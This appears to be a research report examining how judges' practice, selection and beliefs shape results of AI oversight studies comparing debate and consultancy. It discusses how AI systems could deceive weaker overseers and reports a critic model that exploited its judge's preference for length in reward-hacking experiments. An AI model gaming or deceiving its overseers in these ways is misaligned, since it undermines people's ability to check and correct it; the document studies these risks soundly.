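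*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some forecast better than others, and the differences were surprisingly consistent over time. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. If the top performers had mainly been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports no such decline for two years in a row.

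These people are the superforecasters on whom Irving and Askell modelled their superjudges. Their lasting success can't be attributed to practice alone, because the project selected them for past accuracy and then gave them unusually good teammates. This selection was possible because the outcomes of their earlier forecasts were known. A developer could pick overseers in the same way only by using questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the same people were also best at judging questions whose answers are unknown.

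Selection works only when people differ in ability, and they seem to differ much less in lie detection than in forecasting. Science News' *Lie Defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo examined the individual performance of 19,801 judges from 142 studies. Hartwig and Bond summarise the finding as showing that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. There may be rare exceptions. *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), by a different Bond, Gary Bond, reports that two correctional officers were more than 80% accurate at judging videotaped statements by paroled felons, and 90% accurate when tested again. The second result makes luck a less likely explanation, but a developer who needed thousands of overseers couldn't staff a project with people this unusual.

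The tournament's results seem to conflict with Shanteau's list, which includes intelligence analysts among the professionals who performed poorly. They also seem to conflict with earlier research by Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Kahneman and Klein report that the experienced experts he studied were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The two conditions may explain the difference. Long-term political events may be too irregular for anyone to predict, whereas the tournament asked about events within two years, so the cues were probably stronger and forecasters could learn from the results. The two groups of people also differed, so the time horizon may not be the whole explanation.

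An overseer's work could resemble either kind of forecasting. An overseer who predicts whether a system's code will run correctly tomorrow will soon find out, but one who predicts whether the system's research plan will make its successors safe may not find out for years. Practice on the first kind of question could make an overseer skilled at it and still leave them no better than a novice at the second.

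### The common pattern and the missing opponent

The groups that became skilled had informative cues and some way to learn from the results.

| Group | What they practiced | Feedback | Did anyone adapt to fool them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal nurses | Recognising early signs of infection | Quick and clear | No | Some recognised infections before the tests did |
| Police and other professionals | Judging honesty at work | Often missing | Perhaps, over a long time | No better than non-professionals at detecting lies |
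| People in feedback studies | Judging short statements | The correct answer after each verdict | No | Little or no improvement |
| Tournament forecasters | Predicting world events | Outcomes known eventually | No | Some stayed well above average |

Feedback on their verdicts did little to improve people's ability to detect lies, since they had only weak cues to learn from. A study of practiced judges should therefore report the number of sessions and whether judges saw the answers. It should also show that the arguments contained signs of the truth that a judge could learn to recognise, and that a stronger system's arguments would still contain them.

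Almost nothing being judged in these studies was adapting to the judge. Infections don't change their symptoms to deceive nurses, and governments don't choose policies to mislead tournament forecasters. Liars can adapt, and Bond and DePaulo speculate that liars and the people trying to detect their lies may have reached an equilibrium, because people would lie more often if lies were much harder to detect and would rarely try if they were much easier to detect. That equilibrium would have developed between people of roughly equal ability, whereas training could improve an AI system's ability to deceive over millions of attempts while the overseer's abilities stayed much the same.

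None of these judges faced an opponent far more capable than they were. The weaker chess players came closest, but the star player was trying to find the best move, not to mislead them. The research gives good reason to doubt that experience alone makes people better at detecting deception, even by ordinary liars. We can't infer from it how much the skill people do gain would help them against a system that reasons and persuades much better than they do.

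## Whether practice changes which oversight method looks best

A developer choosing between two oversight methods may not need to know exactly how accurate each will be. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell doubt that an absolute result, such as high confidence that a certain form of debate finds the truth, would still hold for advanced AI systems. A method could work on simple tasks and fail later. They suggest that a relative result, such as structure A being reliably better than structure B, may be more likely to carry over.

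Work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games gives this hope a little support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four when the gap in strength between overseer and system was held fixed, though success fell in every game as the system grew stronger. The games set different tasks, so the results don't show which method works best for a given job.

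A relative result also has to hold for different judges. Let P and N stand for the accuracy of practiced and naive judges, with D for debate and C for consultancy. The effect of practice on debate's lead is

change = (P_D − P_C) − (N_D − N_C)

A study of naive judges can identify the better method for practiced judges even if the size of its lead differs between the two groups. If debate leads by ten points among naive judges and by three among practiced ones, a developer would choose debate either way. But if debate leads by ten among naive judges and trails by two among practiced ones, a developer who relied on a study of naive judges would choose the wrong method for professionals.

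Irving and Askell's threshold model is a reason to worry that practice could change which oversight method looks best, because debate could beat a simpler method for people above the threshold and lose to it for people below.

### How practice could favour one method

Practice could help consultancy more than debate. In the compass example, the habit of asking for the lines around a quotation helps most when the judge faces only the dishonest expert, because in a debate the opponent quotes those lines anyway. Suppose that naive judges are right 70% of the time in debate and 60% in consultancy. If practice adds 5 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy, practiced judges score 75% and 77%, and the ranking reverses.

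Practice could also favour debate by teaching judges to wait for a reply before deciding, or to notice which claims an opponent leaves unanswered. Nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger.

Unequal practice can also distort a ranking. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate's ten-point lead with human experts may be partly due to the judges' greater familiarity with debate. But the consultancies came later, when the judges had more experience overall, which would have favoured consultancy.

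### A tempting comparison

Two studies seem to show that practice affects whether debate helps judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from debate among judges hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Michael and colleagues, using questions from the same collection, found a benefit among practiced judges.

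In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, each question had two possible answers. Judges saw an argument for each answer, with short excerpts from the story, and made a judgment. They then read a counter-argument to each side and judged again. For each judgment, they had up to five minutes and could look at the whole story. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the excerpts but no arguments.

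Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses and penalties made answering worthwhile only if a judge was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been more confident than expected.

| What judges saw | When abstaining paid | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | Below 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
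| Story, excerpts and both rounds of arguments | Below 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and excerpts | Below 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, excerpts and both rounds of arguments | Below 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges under the first set of bonuses were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the second set, they were right 83% of the time either way. Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a statistically significant effect. Weak writing is unlikely to explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, both for correct answers and for incorrect ones.

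These judges were not beginners, however. Like many practiced judges, they were selected for ability, judged repeatedly and received feedback. Parrish and colleagues chose 32 people from 144 applicants, favouring those with relevant work such as teaching, writing or law, then kept the 16 who performed best in a pilot. In the pilot, judges learned their results only days after finishing, but in the main experiment they saw their bonus after each question so that they could learn to match their confidence to their accuracy. They probably had less experience of competitive debating than the judges in New York.

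Even if they had been complete beginners, the two studies differ in too many other ways for anyone to credit practice with the different results:

- Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the story, and five minutes of searching may have told them more than the arguments did. Michael and colleagues showed judges only what the debaters quoted.
- The debates in the earlier study ended after one refutation. In the later one, a debater always had to expect another reply.
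- Only the later study let judges question the debaters.
- Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments at all, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy.

The last difference means the studies didn't rank the same two methods. Practiced judges might also gain nothing from debate if they could search the story, and the Upwork judges might have done worse with a single consultant than with two debaters.

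### Debate's lead in four studies

Studies that did compare debate with consultancy give a more consistent picture.

| Study | Practice | Debate | Consultancy | Lead in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | One session | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | About seven to nine sessions of each method | 70.1% | 60.0% | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Repeated sessions with feedback | 84% | 74% | 10 | 1.8 |
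| Khan and colleagues | More than 100 earlier judgments, few with feedback | 88% | 78% | 10 | 2.1 |

Debate leads by nine or ten points in every row, though the judges had very different amounts of practice. This is weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on practice. The studies used different questions and experts, and the lead in the first row could be due to chance. When the judges in New York faced GPT-4 instead of human experts, debate went from ten points ahead to two points behind. Changing the experts can evidently shift the result as much as practice might, so the table could hide a real effect of practice.

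A second difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the effect of practice on debate's lead depends on the scale. Measured in percentage points, the lead hardly changes with practice, but measured in odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), it is larger among the more practiced groups. For Khan and colleagues' judges, the odds of being right were about 7.3 to 1 in debate and 3.5 to 1 in consultancy, so debate's odds were 2.1 times consultancy's. For Carro and colleagues' participants, the ratio was only 1.4. Researchers who want to know whether practice changes the size of the lead therefore have to choose a scale before collecting data, though either scale will show whether the ranking reverses.

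The kind of judge can matter a great deal within one study. Rahman and colleagues found that debate came out ahead among both people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and sceptics, but it improved accuracy by 15.2 points in the first group and 4.7 in the second. These groups differed in belief rather than practice, but the result shows that an average over all judges could be misleading about a particular kind of overseer.

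### Weak and strong AI judges

Researchers can vary a judge's ability more easily when the judge is an AI model. Khan and colleagues found that stronger judge models were more accurate than weaker ones in debate, but hardly so in consultancy. Every judge model without access to the text was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the gap was larger for stronger models.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested "open" versions of debate and consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. When the experts could read a text hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate with consultancy. On tasks without a hidden text, and on tasks that included images, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Judges tended to agree with the consultant, which helped accuracy when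 the consultant was right but left it low when the consultant was wrong. Debate reduced this imbalance, so an overseer who mainly needs to catch a system's errors might prefer it even with lower overall accuracy.

The ranking reversed in an experiment reported in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The experiment compared debate with a method in which two AI models that disagree try to find the right answer together. In each round, the models look for the crux, the specific claim or step they disagree on, and each one either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then the judge gives a verdict.

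A simplified version of their analysis explains why the judge's ability could change the ranking. Let A be the chance that the models agree on the right answer, U the chance that they still disagree at the end, and q the chance that the judge picks correctly between two opposing answers. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, and q is the same under both methods, then

accuracy with disagreement resolution ≈ A + U × q

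accuracy with debate ≈ q

Suppose that A is 60% and U is 4%. Disagreement resolution is then right 62% of the time if the judge guesses and 64% if the judge never makes a mistake. Debate ranges from 50% to 100% over the same span. It becomes the better method once q passes 62.5%, so the method a study favours would depend on how strong its judges are.

The experiments came close to this simple case. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With one pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. The results for that pair cover only 367 questions, so chance could easily explain differences of three or four points. Jiang and colleagues left out the second pair because its judges did not differ enough in ability.

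They also assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. If two models agreed on a false answer, the judge would usually accept it. A stronger AI judge also probably knows more about the subject, and a person wouldn't gain that knowledge by practicing judging. The experiment shows that the ranking of methods may depend on who judges, and that this is most likely when one method relies much more heavily on the judge than the other.

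### A possible reversal among the New York judges

The sessions in New York contain a hint of a similar reversal among people. Michael and colleagues' estimates of how much judges varied come from a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect of each setting from differences between judges. For judge j in setting s,

log-odds of a correct verdict = β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + vₛⱼ

The term β₀ describes an average judge in human debate, and βₛ adjusts it for another setting s. The term uⱼ is judge j's general skill, and vₛⱼ is any extra skill or weakness that judge has in setting s. Log-odds of x correspond to an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

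The researchers estimated β₀ at 1.8 and the variance of general skill at 0.2. In AI consultancy, the setting effect was 0.0 and the extra variance was 2.8. The total variance is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3.0, so the standard deviation is √3.0 = 1.73. A judge one standard deviation below average has log-odds of 1.8 − 1.73 = 0.07, or an accuracy of 52%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Setting | Effect | Extra variance | One standard deviation below average | Average judge | One standard deviation above average |
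|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | 0 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

With human experts, debate leads at all three levels of judge skill. With AI experts, debate leads by eight points among the weaker judges and trails by seven among the stronger ones. The two methods perform equally at about 0.6 standard deviations below average skill, so debate would be the better method for a little over a quarter of judges. This could be because skilled judges knew how to get GPT-4 to reveal that it was misleading them, while the others needed an opposing debater to expose it.

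This reading assumes that the people who were weak in AI consultancy were also weak in AI debate. The model doesn't imply this, because it gives each judge a separate skill term for each setting. Its estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between a judge's skill in the two AI settings. The reversal disappears if we instead compare judges by their general skill and set the separate terms to zero. Consultancy then leads among both weaker judges (79% against 70%) and stronger ones (90% against 85%).

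With only four or five sessions per judge in each AI setting, one or two unusual judges could also produce a large estimate of the variance. The model is also biased because it uses human debate as the reference and fixes the extra variance for that setting at zero. No other setting can then show less spread than human debate, even if judges differed less in that other setting.

The model measures differences between people but has no term for how many sessions a judge had done. The best judges of AI consultants may have learned from experience, or they may have been just as good in their first session.

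### Crossing two methods with two levels of practice

An experiment could settle whether practice changes which method looks best by testing two methods at two levels of practice. Researchers would randomly assign people to practice or no practice, and then to debate or consultancy for the test. The practice group would do equal numbers of debates and consultancies with feedback, so that neither method had an advantage. All four groups would then judge the same new questions, with the same experts and no feedback. The experiment on carrying skill over to a stronger system instead varies the system and can use a single method.

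The number of judgments needed depends on what the researchers want to know. With 80% power, detecting the gap between 84% and 74% takes about 260 independent judgments per group, but detecting a ten-point change in that gap takes about 520 in each of the four groups, or 2,080 in total. The groups have to be twice as large because the change is a difference between two differences, each with its own random error. If naive judges scored near 50%, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, each group would need about 645 judgments.

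These figures assume one judgment per person. If each practiced judge gave ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same judge, each practiced group would need about 990 judgments from 99 people.

Standard labels for effect sizes can make such an experiment seem to need far fewer participants than it does. Carro and colleagues planned for 200 participants to detect a "medium" interaction between the method and judges' prior beliefs. In an experiment with two methods and two kinds of judge, a medium interaction by the same definition would mean that debate's lead differed by about 50 percentage points between the two kinds, if accuracy was near 50%. A ten-point difference would matter to a developer, but a study of 200 people would almost certainly miss it.

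A small study could miss a complete reversal in the ranking, so failing to detect a change wouldn't show that the ranking is the same for practiced and naive judges. Researchers who only want to choose a method should test debate's lead separately in each kind of judge. If the true lead is ten points in both, about 340 independent judgments for each combination of method and kind of judge would give them an 80% chance of confirming the lead in both.

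## What each choice of judges allows a study to claim

A developer may use an oversight study to choose between two methods, or to learn whether anyone can oversee a system with a given method, whether most people can, whether trained staff can, or whether the method will keep working as AI systems improve. The same accuracy figure can be good evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another, depending on who the judges were.

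### Some people can oversee with the method

One capable judge is enough to support this claim. If someone reads debates about 100 questions with two possible answers and gets 65 right, the chance of doing that well by guessing is about 0.2%. It makes sense to test practiced and carefully chosen judges, since the claim doesn't depend on how many others would fail.

The evidence is weaker if researchers test many people and then single out one who succeeded. If 100 people all guessed, there would be a 16% chance that at least one got 65 or more right. Retesting the best performers on new questions would largely solve this problem. For example, retesting the two New York judges who made no mistakes in human debates would have shown how much luck had helped them.

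A null result, in which the method brings no detectable benefit, is weak evidence against this claim because better judges might have succeeded. The evidence is strongest when the judges were the best the researchers could find. To apply a positive result to future oversight, a developer has to assume that enough people of the same ability exist or can be trained.

### Typical people can oversee with it

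A study needs many naive judges from a broad population to claim that people can benefit without preparation. A positive result, like the one Carro and colleagues found for debate, shows this for people like the participants. It applies directly to members of the public who use AI systems. Applying it to professionals requires assuming, as the lower-bound argument does, that practice won't make them worse judges.

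A single session with one verdict per person can't show how accuracy varies between people. If 500 people each give one verdict and 60% are right, every person might have a 60% chance of being right, or a fifth of them might always be right while the rest guess. In the second case, the typical person can't oversee anything. Researchers need several verdicts from each person to tell these cases apart, but by the later verdicts the judges are no longer entirely naive. A short series without feedback is probably the best compromise.

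If a method doesn't help naive judges, it may still help people who understand the task better. But the null result is evidence against giving the same method, with the same instructions, to untrained people.

### Trained staff can oversee with it

Practiced judges support this claim best when their training resembles what the staff will get. Most professional overseers will probably see few correct answers in training, as the judges did in the study by Khan and colleagues.

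A study can show that its procedure produced good judges without showing that training made them better. That is enough for a developer who plans to copy the whole procedure, including how the researchers recruited and selected people. But a developer who wants to save money by dropping the training, or by hiring anyone who applies, needs to know whether the omitted step mattered. Testing that requires a comparison group that skipped the step.

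A null result from practiced judges is stronger evidence than one from beginners, because inexperience is no longer an obvious explanation. But the result is limited to the rules the study used. The selected judges in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, for example, gained nothing from reading arguments, but they could search the story themselves.

The claim also depends on the assumption that the skill will carry over to questions without known answers and to the systems the staff will oversee.

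### One method beats another

A study with either practiced or naive judges can support a ranking of two methods, provided the same kind of judges use both. The developer then has to assume that the ranking would hold for future overseers. A null result is useful only if the study was large enough to rule out a difference that would matter. For example, an estimated lead of two points, with a margin of error of ten, is compatible with a large advantage for either method.

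Judges' prior beliefs, like their practice, could change a ranking. In their study of COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by these beliefs. They counted a judge as a sceptic if the judge thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics.

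Debate improved both groups' accuracy about equally. The difference between these figures came from consultancy, so they don't measure how much debate helped each group.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In the published counts, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%. When the consultant defended a false answer, mainstream judges were right 29% of the time and sceptics 47%. When the consultant defended the true answer, the figures were 86% and 82%. The sceptics may have been harder to persuade in general, which helped them against a dishonest consultant. An overseer's willingness to trust an AI system could therefore matter as much as their experience.

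The evidence that the two groups responded differently to the two methods is still tentative (p = 0.13), and debate's lead among sceptics was not statistically significant by itself. Researchers might have reported that debate and consultancy performed about the same if they had recruited only sceptics, but would have reported a large advantage for debate if they had recruited only people with mainstream views.

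The overall ten-point lead may also partly reflect who judged the debates. All 68 judges did their consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and had passed another round of selection. Accuracy before the sessions was similar under both methods (63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy), so the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But people chosen for careful reasoning might make better use of any argument, which would affect only their accuracy after the sessions.

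Comparing the 51 people's debates with their own consultancies would control for the selection but not for the difference in practice. Putting the two methods in random order would control for both. The lead may also depend on the topic. In the abstract of the conference version, Rahman and colleagues report a lead of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Researchers can sometimes test the conditions that a ranking depends on. Before using a critic with an AI judge, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends asking whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding a critic lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. A developer could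 ask the same questions about human overseers, but the experiments don't show that these conditions work the same way for people.

### The method will hold as systems grow stronger

A study that uses only one AI system can't show how judges' accuracy changes with AI strength, whichever judges take part. Testing practiced and naive judges against the same system gives an accuracy figure for each group, but both are at a single level of strength. Researchers need at least two levels to measure a change.

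Suppose one method gives 80% accuracy today and loses six points with each new generation of AI systems, while another starts at 75% and loses two. After three generations, the first method is at 62% and the second at 69%. The first method would score higher in a study of today's system, and better judges wouldn't reveal that its accuracy falls faster.

Two levels of strength still leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers collect 400 independent verdicts at each level, find accuracy close to 75% at both, and project the trend three steps further. Even if the trend is a straight line, the margin of error on the projected accuracy is about 21 points either way. The projection is 4a₂ − 3a₁, where a₁ and a₂ are the two measured accuracies, so it multiplies the random error in a₁ by three and in a₂ by four.

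Unchanged accuracy supports this claim, so researchers can't just report that they found no significant decline, because a small study would often miss one. They have to show that the data rule out a decline large enough to matter.

The claim also requires varying the debaters' strength in a way that matches the danger. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used debaters ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest. Judges were slightly more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, mainly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. This is mildly encouraging, but the debaters were existing models instructed to debate. A system trained against its judge might be more dangerous than one that is only more capable.

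*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer because the system improved during the experiment while the AI judge stayed the same. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable as training continued without a critic, but adding one kept them reliable for much longer. The system's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

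The range of strength was modest, however. The judge could solve about 67% of the same problems alone, and the system started slightly below that level. The result also depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Researchers can claim that the method held up over this range and under these rules. Anyone who applies it to a far stronger system has to assume that no new way of exploiting the judge appears beyond that range.

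### How selection changes the claim

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how much can depend on which people a study leaves out. Two groups of five people worked with a 52-billion-parameter language model, which would be far from the frontier today. One group answered exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories. After answering 100 questions with the model's help, each person answered 100 different ones alone.

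When participants worked alone, one person in each group did far better than the others, scoring 84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. These two people also beat the model, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them to preserve the sandwiching design.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Four remaining people alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
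| Four people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of the four, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Excluded person alone | 84% | 89% |
| Published estimates for specialists | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment supports the claim that some people who know less than a model can get better answers by questioning it than either could produce alone. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model's help. But eight people are too few to represent the public, and all of them saw the correct answers as they went. The model's help also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. When the weighted vote was at the highest possible confidence, it was right only 88% of the time in the story group and 81% in the exam group.

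The exclusions made the benefit look larger than it would have been for all ten original people. On the exam questions, the remaining four people scored an average of 18.2 points higher with the model's help. If the excluded person's score had stayed the same, the average gain for all five would have been 14.6 points. Under the same assumption, the gain on the stories would have fallen from 28.2 points to 22.6. The main finding would still have held, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to notice when assistance doesn't help.

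Selecting judges on the same scores used as the baseline can by itself create an apparent benefit. Suppose five people are equally able, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. After 100 questions, the luckiest would score about six points above 60% on average, and removing that person would leave the others averaging about 1.4 points below 60%. The gaps in this experiment were 27 and 40 points, so luck can't explain them. Still, a separate screening test would avoid the problem.

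In both groups, the excluded person working alone outscored the other four people voting together with the model's help. An employer who only wanted correct answers would have done better to hire the two excluded people. That option disappears when a system has more knowledge than any person, which is the situation the experiment was meant to prepare for. The researchers could instead have given the two strongest participants harder questions, which would have restored the model's advantage without removing anyone.

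Removing the weakest judges, as Khan and colleagues did, changes the claim from one about typical people to one about the sort of people a developer might hire. Suppose that judges' true accuracies follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of ten points. Removing the bottom quarter raises the average of those who remain to about 74%, although no judge has improved. The higher figure is a fair estimate if the developer will select overseers in the same way, but too optimistic otherwise.

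Why a study removes people matters as well as how many it removes. Removing the most knowledgeable people preserves the judges' disadvantage, though some of those removed may be excellent judges of arguments. Removing the worst judges, who may know nothing about the subject, changes how well the group copes with that disadvantage. A study can reasonably do both, but its results then apply to capable judges who know little about the subject.

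### Language models as a third kind of stand-in

AI judges are cheaper than people, and researchers can choose models of different ability and run each on thousands of questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an early large study of this kind, used four models as judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. When the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets.

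On questions without a hidden text, whether debate beat the no-assistance baseline depended on the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without debate, and so did the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debaters' model. Researchers who had tested only two of these judges could have concluded either that debate helps more as judges improve or that it helps less, depending on which two they picked.

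The paper lists the absence of human judges among its limitations and describes people's ability to follow arguments by superhuman AI as a key uncertainty. It also suggests that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models whose training mostly rewards direct answers. In that respect, the models may have resembled naive judges. Showing them up to six worked examples made no significant difference, but six examples is very little practice.

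Later work gives mixed evidence on whether AI judges can replace people in experiments. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models against human ratings of 1,994 items and placed 27 in its top tier for agreement with people. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and the human raters averaged 0.80 with one another. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that how well models substituted for people varied greatly between datasets, although newer and larger models generally did better. It also found that models could be inconsistent when rating the same item again.

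Even when a model and a person agree closely on ordinary ratings, a clever false argument may fool one more often than the other. Carro and colleagues tested people and models on debates from the same set and found that the people improved, while the models' results were mixed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate did not beat consultancy. An oversight study needs judges who make the same kinds of mistakes as the overseers, because those are the mistakes an AI system could exploit.

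An AI judge can be as accurate as human judges and still be a poor model of them, because it can make mistakes on different cases. In the COVID-19 study, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, yet human and AI verdicts agreed in only 67.9% of cases. If their mistakes had been completely unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These AI judges were right up to 78.5% of the time after debates. They may be promising as overseers, but as simulations of the participants they were about eight percentage points too accurate, and they agreed with people no more after debates than before.

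AI judges can instead supplement human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every case while people rate a sample, with more of the human ratings going to the kinds of cases where the model predicts human ratings poorly. The more closely human and AI verdicts match, the fewer human verdicts are needed. In a simple version of this design, with unlimited AI verdicts, the number needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between whether the person is right and whether the model is right.

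The figures for debate in the COVID-19 study imply that the person and the model were both right in about 53.9% of cases, compared with 48.9% if their mistakes had been unrelated. The correlation is then

ρ ≈ (0.539 − 0.489) / 0.210 ≈ 0.24

where 0.210 is the variance of a verdict that is right about 70% of the time. The square of 0.24 is about 0.06, so even free and unlimited AI verdicts would have saved only about 6% of the human ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they would have saved 64%.

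A large number of AI verdicts can also make a study's sample seem larger than it is. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, but these came from only eight models, whereas their 507 human decisions came from several hundred people. Running one model 10,000 times measures that model precisely but reveals little about how much other judges would differ. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voting together were not clearly more accurate than three.

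Much of this objection disappears when the future overseer will be an AI model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a weaker judge because a developer may one day use an older model to supervise the training of its successor. The judge is then an early example of the overseer rather than a substitute for a person. The researchers still have to assume that results on mathematics problems with checkable answers will carry over to work that nobody can check.

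### The main studies compared

For each study, the table gives the strongest claim its design supports and a tempting claim it doesn't support.

| Study | Judges | Practice | Correct answers shown | Selection | Claim supported | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Eight hired workers | 100 questions with the model | After every question | Best unaided performer removed from each group | Some people who know less than a model can get better answers by using it | Typical people would gain as much |
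| Parrish and colleagues | 16 freelancers | Repeated questions | Results shown after every question | Best performers in a pilot | Short debates added little for selected judges who could search the story | Debate is no better than consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Repeated sessions over months | After every session | Mostly experienced debaters | With human experts, debate beat consultancy for practiced judges | Practice made the judges accurate |
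| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators | More than 100 earlier judgments | For 24 easy questions | Agreement with others and quality of explanations | Selected and practiced staff can judge hard questions without further feedback | Untrained people would do as well |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people for consultancy, 51 of them for debate | About seven consultancies, then about nine debates | No feedback described | Prior beliefs, then engagement | Accuracy rose after debate in both belief groups | The method alone caused debate's ten-point lead |
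| Carro and colleagues | 507 human decisions | One session each | No | Attention and speed checks | People without practice can benefit from a debate | Trained staff would gain the same amount |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Four AI models | None in the main tests | No | Models of different ability | Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers for these AI judges | People can follow arguments by superhuman AI |
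| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | One AI model | None | No | A weaker model than the system in training | A critic kept an AI judge reliable for longer as the system improved | Human judges would hold up equally well |
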